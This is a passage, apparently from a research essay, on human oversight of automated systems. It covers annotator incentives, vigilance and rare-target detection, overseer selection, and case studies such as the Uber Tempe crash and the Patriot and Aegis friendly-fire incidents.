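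A rough calculation shows how large a bonus for correct labels might need to be. Suppose a careful label takes a minute, a careless one takes 20 seconds, and the annotator's time is worth $12 an hour. The extra 40 seconds then cost the annotator about 13 cents. Suppose also that care raises accuracy from 70% to 95%, and that the firm checks one label in ten and pays a bonus for each one it finds correct. Care then raises the chance of a bonus by only 2.5 percentage points, so an annotator who thinks only about money would need a bonus of more than $5.33 to take care. If the firm checked every label, 54 cents would be enough. But if it checks labels by comparing annotators with one another, it will also pay them for making the same mistakes as their colleagues.

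Financial incentives can reduce effort. *When financial incentives backfire* (2020) describes an experiment that randomly assigned health workers in Uganda either to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers visited substantially fewer households. However, the experiment changed the task as well as the pay, because selling medicine is harder than giving it away.

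Telling annotators what their work is for costs almost nothing. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2013) tested its effect on about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers who labelled medical images. Some learned that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers, some received no explanation, and others learned that their labels would be discarded. Compared with the workers who received no explanation, those who knew the purpose labelled more images, with no significant difference in accuracy. Those who expected their labels to be discarded labelled as many images as the group without an explanation, but less accurately. For the quality of labels, explaining the purpose of the work may therefore matter less than making sure it doesn't seem pointless.

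### Annotators who hand the work to AI

An annotator who earns a fixed amount per task can save effort by having a chatbot do it. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and such methods sometimes miss language model use or detect it where there was none. In a follow-up on a similar task, they and three colleagues estimated that around 30% of workers had used one. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

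*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants from an online research platform admitted using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. People may under-report this, so the true share could be higher.

None of these figures measures how often annotators use AI to choose a label. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so annotators have less reason to cheat, but a choice copied from an AI also leaves no suspicious prose. The tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues suggests that hidden check questions may not reveal it either.

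When an annotator uses a chatbot to label data, the developer pays for an independent human judgement and doesn't get one. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model under test, the developer won't find those mistakes by checking the model against the labels. The labels aren't necessarily less accurate overall, and on some tasks using AI would probably improve them.

### Time limits, unpaid work and monitoring

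Some annotators describe working conditions that encourage rushing. One communications expert told bianet that the client on her project drastically cut the time allowed for each task and that annotators got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project also tripled. She spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen for new tasks, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to 3 hours in total over her last two weeks.

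Not paying for tasks that run over a time limit could particularly harm the quality of annotations on difficult items. Suppose an annotator earns $10 per task with a limit of 15 minutes, and that out of every ten tasks, eight take 10 minutes to do properly and two take 25. Someone who does all ten properly works for 130 minutes and gets paid for eight, or about $37 an hour. Someone who guesses on the two hard ones when the time runs out works for 110 minutes and gets paid for all ten, or about $55 an hour. Annotators therefore earn nearly 50% more per hour by guessing on the items where a developer most needs care. Careful annotators may also be more likely to leave, since they have the most to gain from doing so.

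Annotators on the same project also found it hard to object. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changed guidelines, and some put "No DMs!" on their profiles. Many annotators worried that a single badly rated task could end their contract. An annotator who thinks an instruction is wrong therefore has good reason to follow it without objecting, and the mistake spreads to everyone's labels.

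Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software. According to Mint, its purpose is to check that they work during the hours they bill and don't let AI do the job. bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims about unpaid waiting, intrusive screen monitoring and other matters. Monitoring might catch cheats, but it might also discourage people from pausing to think if they believe the software counts a still screen as idleness.

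These are reports by workers and claims in lawsuits, so they don't measure how the conditions affect the labels. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to talk to a journalist. Some annotators like the work, and a former motoring journalist told Mint that criticising AI-written news articles had improved his own writing. bianet also cites research linking electronic monitoring to poorer mental health, but monitored jobs may be worse in other ways, and poorer mental health doesn't necessarily make annotators less accurate. A firm could measure the effect of time limits by randomly assigning different limits to annotators labelling the same items, then comparing their accuracy on items with known answers.

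### Whether the overseer wants to prevent harm

An overseer has to be willing to stop the system, as well as make an effort. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* includes this willingness among its conditions as "fitting intentions", meaning intentions that suit the person's role or another relevant standard. Someone who understands the system, has the power to stop it and is fully alert will still be ineffective if they aren't willing to make the effort to reduce a risk.

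Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian government system known as Robodebt compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many approved them without a proper check. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) attributes this partly to targets that rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and concludes that the staff's intentions didn't fit their role. But staff who met the targets were doing the job as management had defined it. The EDPS therefore uses a stricter standard, under which an overseer must also consider the interests of the people the decision affects.

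A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre suggests that many people adopt their employer's aims. As the EDPS describes it, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others with recommendations from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness even when nobody had stated those interests explicitly. Choosing overseers with strong principles might help, but this result suggests that the employer's goals matter a great deal.

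According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, work that overseers find meaningful may encourage them to have intentions that fit their role, but it can't rule out conflicts of interest.

### When overriding costs the overseer

Even people who want to prevent harm may hesitate to object if they would be penalized for being wrong. Suppose letting a system's error through does 9 units of harm, while stopping a correct output does 1. An overseer who cares only about harm should override the system whenever the chance that it is wrong is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%.

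Now suppose the employer punishes mistaken overrides but never punishes anyone for following the system, and the overseer gives the punishment the same weight as 12 units of harm. A mistaken override now counts as 13 units to the overseer, and a missed error still counts as 9. The overseer will object only when the chance of an error is above 13/(9 + 13), or 59%. The overseer cares as much about preventing harm as before and detects errors just as well, but no longer objects when the chance of an error is between 10% and 59%. An outsider might mistake this silence for automation bias.

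Punishing both kinds of mistake equally doesn't solve the problem. If the overseer also expects a 12-unit punishment for each missed error, the threshold falls only to 13/(21 + 13), or 38%. The EDPS warns more generally against using overseers as scapegoats. It cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who compares overseers to a car's crumple zone because they absorb the blame when an automated system fails.

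Other overseers have no real authority. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised Ofqual, but however committed its members were, they had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. The rules allowed advisers to change the result, but advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, advisers changed fewer than one result in a hundred.

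### What override rates can show

Advisers in Poland, who overrode the system less than 1% of the time, were probably rubber-stamping its results. But a low override rate isn't enough to show this without knowing how often the system is wrong. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, advisers who change 1% of its results could be correcting every error and nothing else.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. These doctors clearly felt free to object, but many of the alerts were of little use, so the figures reflect the quality of the alerts more than the doctors' courage. Doctors who dismiss nearly every alert can also dismiss an important one.

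A more informative approach is to compare override rates when the system is right and when it is wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova did this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment. Because of a software fault, staff saw some incorrect risk scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. So an obstacle to overriding doesn't always stop people from objecting, at least when they have other information about the case. We can't tell from the study how many more errors staff would have corrected without the approval rule.

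An employer who finds that overseers rarely correct errors needs to know whether they failed to notice them or noticed and kept quiet. Seeded failures alone can't show this, because both count as misses. Before overseers decide what to do, the employer can have them record how likely they think it is that the system is wrong, and keep those records from their managers. If overseers rate many seeded failures as likely errors but let them through anyway, hiring more perceptive people will not help.

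## Vigilance, rare failures and stress

Even a skilled, motivated overseer who is free to object can miss a failure after three uneventful hours. Long watches and rare failures can each make overseers less likely to notice a failure, and a short selection test usually includes neither condition.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he reproduced their task in a laboratory. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank white face in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. In a two-hour watch, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection with time on watch the vigilance decrement.

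*Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that the clock test was meant for recruiting radar operators, but even highly motivated people struggled to keep watch for the length of the test without mistakes. Changing the conditions worked better. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback could reduce or remove the decline in performance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect.

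Researchers still disagree about what declines during prolonged monitoring. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal but could tell signals from non-signals as well as before. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that the ability to tell them apart declined. People may also stop looking for a while. They then report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater reluctance and reduced ability. The recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues review mostly point to reluctance and lapses of attention.

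If overseers become reluctant to report problems, employers could help by changing the consequences overseers face for a mistaken override. Hiring people who are better at spotting problems won't help much if they stop looking.

The decline also depends on the task. In *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, 24 of 25 people got worse over time on a dynamic version of the task, while all but one got better on a static version. Since nearly everyone changed in the same direction on each version, the task probably affects performance over time more than the choice of operator does.

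### Rare targets

Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, so an observer who looked away missed it. Airport screeners and radiologists can look at an image until they choose to move on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*), but they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

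This is called the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, and drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the studies). Real targets are often rarer than the ones Wolfe used. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate in airport checks well below 1%.

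People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people about mind wandering during searches with rare and common targets, and their title states the conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. But these also raised false alarms, so people had probably become more willing to say "yes" rather than better at searching. Rewards help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different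 targets were unequal, but rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

### Why a more reliable AI is harder to oversee

The same problem arises when the rare target is an AI system's mistake. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 outputs and misses failures at the rates in Wolfe's experiment. If half the outputs are wrong, the overseer misses 350 of the 5,000 failures. If 1% are wrong, the overseer misses 30 of the 100 failures. The AI that fails less often is still much safer, but the overseer catches only 70% of its failures, compared with 93% for the other.

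This can badly mislead a company that tests its overseers on material full of errors. The company would expect them to miss 7 of the 100 failures, when they would miss 30.

A more reliable AI could make the system less safe, though the low-prevalence effect alone is unlikely to do this. If an update halves the number of failures, more harm gets through only if the overseer's miss rate more than doubles. In Wolfe's experiment, the miss rate rose about fourfold while targets became 50 times rarer. The danger is greater if the overseer stops looking altogether. If that overseer used to catch 70% of failures, the AI has to fail 70% less often to keep the system as safe as it was.

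### Who finds rare targets

People differ widely in how many rare targets they find. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, had 141 students look for a T among 24 similar shapes. The T was present in 10% of the displays in one part of the session and 50% in another. Accuracy, measured as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, averaged 56% with common targets and 40% with rare ones. The standard deviation of students' accuracy with rare targets was about 21 percentage points, roughly twice what chance would produce with 27 targets per student.

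The students also took several short tests and a personality questionnaire, which correlated with their accuracy on rare targets as follows.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on common targets | 0.67 |
| Visual working memory | 0.29 |
| Vigilance | 0.29 |
| Attentional control | 0.28 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.04 |

Accuracy on common targets explains 45% of the variance by itself (0.67²). Peltier and Becker emphasise that five measures together explained more than half, so the other four add little. An employer could therefore learn most of what this battery offers from a short work sample with plenty of targets. Such a test would be more useful for ranking candidates than for predicting how many targets each will miss at work.

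The vigilance result is less informative than it looks. The students pressed a button whenever an X followed an A, and their score was the change in accuracy between the first and last quarters of a 15-minute test. Their accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points on average, so the test hardly reproduced the decline that occurs on a long watch. The study, which took place in one session, also can't show whether the same students would do best months later, or with targets in 0.3% of displays instead of 10%.

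Some evidence suggests that differences in attention between people are stable from day to day. *Workers' whole day workload and next day cognitive performance* collected 759 daily observations from 56 people. On a test of sustained attention, the standard deviation was 0.53 between people and 0.33 within the same person. About 70% of the variance was therefore between people, which is enough to make selection worth trying. The remaining 30% also matters, because even a good overseer will have bad days.

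General ability and personality are weaker predictors of vigilance. A meta-analysis cited in *Towards a Process Model of Sustained Attention Tests* found an average correlation of 0.29 between sustained attention and reasoning, so a reasoning test would miss many people who sustain attention well. An earlier meta-analysis of 53 studies found that introverts detect more signals than extraverts in sustained-attention tasks. Peltier and Becker also name introversion as a predictor, but the correlation for extraversion in their data was too small to distinguish from chance.

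Selecting overseers for conscientiousness may not improve how well they sustain attention. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* found that conscientiousness was related to how much people said their minds wandered, but not to a broader factor that also drew on their performance. Conscientious people may just describe themselves as more attentive. However, these were laboratory tasks, in which almost everyone tries. Conscientiousness might matter more on an unsupervised night shift, where people can choose not to watch.

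### Stress

Overseers may be bored for hours and then suddenly have to deal with an emergency, and both boredom and stress can impair attention. Hemmerich and colleagues explain that people take in information best at a moderate level of arousal, the body's general readiness to react. Drowsy people take in too little, while over-aroused people react to things that don't matter. Applicants tested in a quiet room are probably neither drowsy nor over-aroused, so the test may not show how well they would perform in those states.

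Stress can also change who performs best. In 2005 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr gave students arithmetic problems, first in calm conditions and then with money, a partner's reward and an audience's judgement at stake. Students with high working-memory capacity did better than the others on hard problems when calm, but they lost that advantage under pressure, while students with less capacity hardly got worse. Beilock and Carr attribute this to worry, which uses up the working memory that had given the first group its advantage.

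If this finding also applies to oversight, it would weaken the case for choosing overseers by working memory, which was one of Peltier and Becker's predictors. The experiment used arithmetic rather than visual search, and its students might have lost some money, a much milder threat than an operator faces when a mistake might cause a death. It is still a good reason to include pressure in the selection test. An employer could give applicants the same task twice, once calmly and once with a time limit and alarms, and check whether their ranking changes. Choosing people by how little their score drops would need far more test items, as would choosing them by their gain from AI.

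Asking applicants about their temperament is easier but probably less useful. *A Nomothetic Span Approach* found that neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, was modestly related to less consistent attention. This link is too weak to justify rejecting individuals, and applicants can easily guess which answers the employer wants.

### Choosing airport screeners

The best evidence for selecting people for this kind of work comes from airport security. At busy times, screeners have about four seconds to decide whether a bag is safe. They need to know what prohibited items look like in an X-ray image, which they can learn. They also need to recognise items that are rotated, partly hidden or in a crowded bag, and training improves this ability only to a degree.

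The X-Ray Object Recognition Test measures the second ability. Applicants see 256 black-and-white X-ray images for four seconds each. Half contain a gun or a knife, which people can recognise without training. The test systematically varies rotation, overlap and crowding, and the score reflects both hits and false alarms.

In a 2006 conference paper, Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger compared 86 screeners' test scores with their detection performance over 17 months of work. Airports project fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and record which ones each screener catches. The correlation between test scores and detection was 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.22 to 0.57. This evidence is unusually direct because it is based on detection at work rather than a supervisor's opinion. However, the screeners had been hired without the test, so the correlation doesn't show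 how well the test predicts the later performance of applicants who have never screened a bag. A test of knowledge about prohibited items, which people can study for, had a higher correlation of 0.54.

After an employer began using the test for hiring, the researchers compared 101 screeners hired with it, who had about a year's experience, with 453 hired earlier without it. The new group did much better on the test of prohibited items, by about 1.6 standard deviations as calculated from the published statistics.

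Selection can't plausibly explain a gap that large. Scores on the two tests correlated 0.61, so by the formula for the gain from selection, the employer would have had to hire only about the best 1% of applicants to produce it. The screeners hired with the test were also younger, with an average age of 35, compared with 49 for the others. Group membership accounted for about 28% of the variance in scores before adjustment for age and experience, but only 7% after it.

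Even the 7% is uncertain. Everyone in the older group had at least two years' experience, and nearly everyone in the newer group had about one, so no statistical adjustment could compare people with equal experience. The hiring method was not assigned at random, and the study measured detection on another test rather than at work. *Increased detection performance in airport security screening using the X-Ray ORT* was not peer-reviewed. CASRA (2019), the Swiss company that offers the test, advertises 20% better detection among screeners selected with it, so it has a commercial interest in a large effect.

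The test probably does identify better screeners, but this comparison doesn't show how much using it improved detection. Half the test's images contain a weapon, so its scores also can't show how often a screener will miss weapons that hardly ever appear. Peltier and Becker's correlation of 0.67 suggests that the best scorers would still tend to find more of these rare weapons.

Practice complements selection in X-ray screening. Hardmeier and colleagues report that a training program called X-Ray Tutor improves detection performance by reducing false alarms, as screeners learn to tell weapons from similar harmless objects. Schwaninger and Wales, who studied screeners after a year of computer-based training, recommend both testing applicants and giving each screener extra practice in weak areas. An airport needs testing to screen out applicants who would still struggle with crowded bags after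 training, and it needs training because even talented screeners have to learn what a bomb looks like.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if it failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that recruitment that appeared careful gave little protection.

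Uber's hiring requirements and the operator's driving record, training and work history did not measure whether she watched the road. Uber required candidates to have driving experience and few recent violations. The operator had four violations in ten years and no reportable crashes on her record. She had completed three weeks of training, which included practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians, and had covered the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her, and a few months before the crash it had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

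She was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, once for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering in time.

The operator had been driving for about 45 minutes, and the show had been playing throughout the trip, so her distraction wasn't the gradual decline that Mackworth measured. After 73 uneventful runs, she may well have stopped expecting to be needed. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less closely when it rarely fails. Because a vigilance test measures ability, it would not have shown whether she would actually watch the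 road for an hour.

The company had also removed safeguards that might have compensated for her inattention. Until the autumn of 2017, each car had two operators, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet so it could run more cars. The second operator could also spot hazards and, as the NTSB notes, served as a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities.

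Each car had a camera that filmed the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. As a hypothetical example, if an operator uses a phone on one shift in five and managers review one shift in 100, the operator will work 500 shifts, on average, before being caught. Even with infrequent checks, Uber had identified 18 other operators who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

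The car also had weaknesses. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Once a crash was unavoidable, the system was designed not to brake hard, even to reduce the force of the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In later tests reproducing the situation, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

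The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Further factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

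The order of that list doesn't show how much each cause contributed. An attentive operator could have prevented the death, and a second operator or the Volvo's original braking system might have too. Employers need to know which change would prevent the most future accidents. Better vetting could have reduced the number of operators who used phones, but Uber had no record of which operators watched the road, so it had nothing to validate a selection test against.

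After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, expanded training and installed cameras that raise an alert within seconds when the driver looks away. It made these changes together, along with changes to the software, so its later safety record couldn't show which of them helped. The crash shows that a clean record and a good appraisal are poor evidence that an operator pays attention if nobody has checked, though one crash can't show that selection never works.

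### Tired annotators and long shifts with AI agents

Annotators get tired and bored too. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) proposes assigning each item according to annotators' past accuracy and their current mood and fatigue. In tests, this reduced labelling errors compared with ignoring mood and fatigue. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue would worsen their performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in others, so a method that accounts for fatigue would naturally do better. The tests show that the method can use this information, but not how much fatigue harms real labels or whether a firm could measure it reliably.

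A firm could cheaply test whether annotators become less accurate during a shift by showing them the same items, with known answers, early and late in the shift, in random order. If accuracy falls, the firm could then give randomly chosen annotators a break to see whether breaks help. Comparing the annotators would also show whether some tire much less than others, which the firm would need to know before selecting for stamina.

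The low-prevalence effect is another reason to raise the share of harmful items before annotators see the data. The effect may be weaker for text than for X-rays. Injuries were rare in Redwood Research's test set, but each of its two annotators would have missed only about 8% of the recorded injuries even if every disagreement between them was an injury that one had overlooked. That is far below the 30% missed in Wolfe's experiment, though it excludes injuries that both annotators overlooked.

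Supervising AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can require people to watch for long periods for rare failures that are hard to see. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed silent defects even during short tasks. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, an undated summary by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), warns that people take over from AI poorly when they are not actively involved in a task, and recommends testing the human and the AI together. This is expert advice, not an experimental result, but a company could test it on its own staff by randomly assigning supervisors to watch agents for 30 minutes or four hours, with defects in 1% or 10% of the results. This would separate the effect of time from the effect of rarity.

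The same people would need to do both the shortest, easiest version of the task and the longest, hardest one. If those who catch the most defects in the first half hour also catch the most in the fourth hour, a short test is good enough for hiring. If the ranking changes, the company would have to test applicants on a full shift or shorten everyone's watches.

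## Patriot and Aegis: similar automation, different crews

Air-defence crews may watch a radar screen for weeks before they have to decide, in seconds, whether to fire. The US Army and Navy have both used highly automated air-defence systems since the 1980s. The Army's Patriot launches missiles from the ground, and the Navy's Aegis launches them from warships. Both have been involved in shooting down the wrong aircraft. The two services gave their crews very different guidance about trusting the computer, so comparing them looks like a natural test of how much the crew matters.

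### Comparable modes

Both systems follow aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles towards targets. The record of one moving object is called a track. Crews and computers identify a track from its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Kahn and colleagues match the two systems' modes roughly as follows.

| Who does what | Patriot | Aegis |
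|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies tracks | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Computer identifies tracks | Automatic identification | Three functions, usable separately or together |
| Computer picks targets, crew fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| Computer fires unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

The two systems' automation isn't identical. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He was told that its automatic logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and the computer is much more likely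 to misidentify something.

The Army therefore told crews at first not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step. Patriot's performance against the Scuds is disputed, but the Army was very confident in the system after the war.

### How each service prepared its crews

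By 2002, official Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit Patriot to its operators, describes a culture in Patriot units that stressed "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but operators' training didn't cover this.

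Hawley also says that the Army reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews after 1991. He gives no figures for the cuts, but Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) estimate in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that, a few years after the war in Iraq began, a new officer could qualify for a Patriot crew in about eight months and an enlisted soldier in about nine. More than half of the enlisted soldiers' initial course covered maintenance. An Israeli officer in the equivalent Patriot post needed at least 31 months to qualify, and US air traffic controllers needed 28 to 40 months.

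Both benchmarks combine training with selection. Israel chose its officer candidates from the best sergeants who had completed advanced Patriot training, and US air traffic controllers had to pass aptitude tests before their training began. Hawley and colleagues don't compare error rates. Even if the Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, the difference could come from selection, the extra two years or both.

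The US Army tended to put inexperienced people in key Patriot posts. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes how the Army staffed crews a decade after the 2003 incidents. The officer who usually decides whether to fire can be a lieutenant or a warrant officer. The Army picks warrant officers, who are technical specialists, from sergeants with strong records on Patriot and trains them for another 35 weeks. New lieutenants rarely have any air-defence experience, and only part of their 18-week basic course covers Patriot.

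Several warrant officers said they had held the firing post, but the researchers saw only lieutenants in it. The officer's assistant is normally a sergeant, but the researchers also saw lower-ranking soldiers doing that job, including one private. The Army had a demanding selection process for Patriot experts but, at least in these units, didn't use it to fill the firing post, where a mistake could be fatal.

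Crews also changed too often. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) attributes some of the turnover to fighting two wars at once, but a considerable amount to the Army's normal personnel system. People moved on before they became proficient, so even better recruits might have left too soon.

The Navy relied more on people. On Aegis, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues cite a 1991 training manual that warns crews that the IFF equipment may be faulty. But the same passage instructs them to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, so crews who distrust their equipment aren't necessarily slower to fire.

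### The Tornado and the F/A-18

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units fired at 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died.

In the first incident, Patriot classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules allowed a unit to defend itself against such a missile. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and Patriot shot the aircraft down.

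Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units switch their launchers to standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

The second incident happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that Patriot reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion, which controls several firing units, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either didn't know or forgot that the units below were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

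An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that it had fired at an F/A-18. Because of the precaution, an order that sounded like preparation had become an order to fire.

Accounts differ on how much the operators decided. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target. They probably mean the Tornado, since Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18. They also count a third friendly-fire incident, in which a Patriot battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system and attacked.

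Two of Patriot's 11 engagements were wrong, and the Army considered that 18% rate unacceptable. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The 18% is also a share of engagements, not a false-alarm rate in the usual sense, which would require knowing how many friendly aircraft Patriot tracked without firing at them.

After the second incident, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, and it was lucky that no more came.

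### When the crew adds nothing

One of Hawley's main conclusions is that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. An invented example shows what this means and when it holds. Suppose the computer mistakes 100 friendly aircraft for missiles. The table shows how many of these aircraft each of three kinds of crew would fire at.

| Crew | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
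|---|---|---|
| Accepts every computer decision | 100 | 100 |
| Recognises 60 of the errors in time | 40 | 40 |
| Always hesitates and does nothing | 0 | 100 |

Hawley's claim fits the first crew, whose presence makes no difference in either mode. It doesn't fit the third crew, whose inaction prevents a launch in semi-automatic mode, even against a real missile, but allows one in automatic mode. Patriot crews were probably closest to the first, since they had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

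Better training would move a crew from the first row to the second only if the crew had the time and information to recognise an error. With under ten seconds to decide, even an expert might recognise very few errors. Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system. General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory for the review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under those conditions, which fits the laboratory research on vigilance.

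### Iran Air Flight 655

The Navy's experience shows that leaving more to people has its own risks. In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian vessels when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn and colleagues present this as harm from a bias against automation, but the crew could also have simply misread the display under stress. The distinction matters because teaching crews to trust the computer more won't help if they misread what it shows.

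The case is weaker evidence about well-prepared crews than it first appears. The manual that Kahn and colleagues cite as evidence of the Navy's sceptical attitude dates from three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned. Hawley and colleagues report that the Navy spent more than ten years on research after the shootdown and concluded that Aegis operators needed more practice making decisions in ambiguous situations, and that crews needed to train as teams.

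A crew that accepted the computer's identification would have spared Flight 655 in 1988, while a more sceptical crew might have spared the Tornado in 2003. Selecting operators for either general trust or general scepticism might therefore have prevented only one of these losses.

### What the comparison can separate

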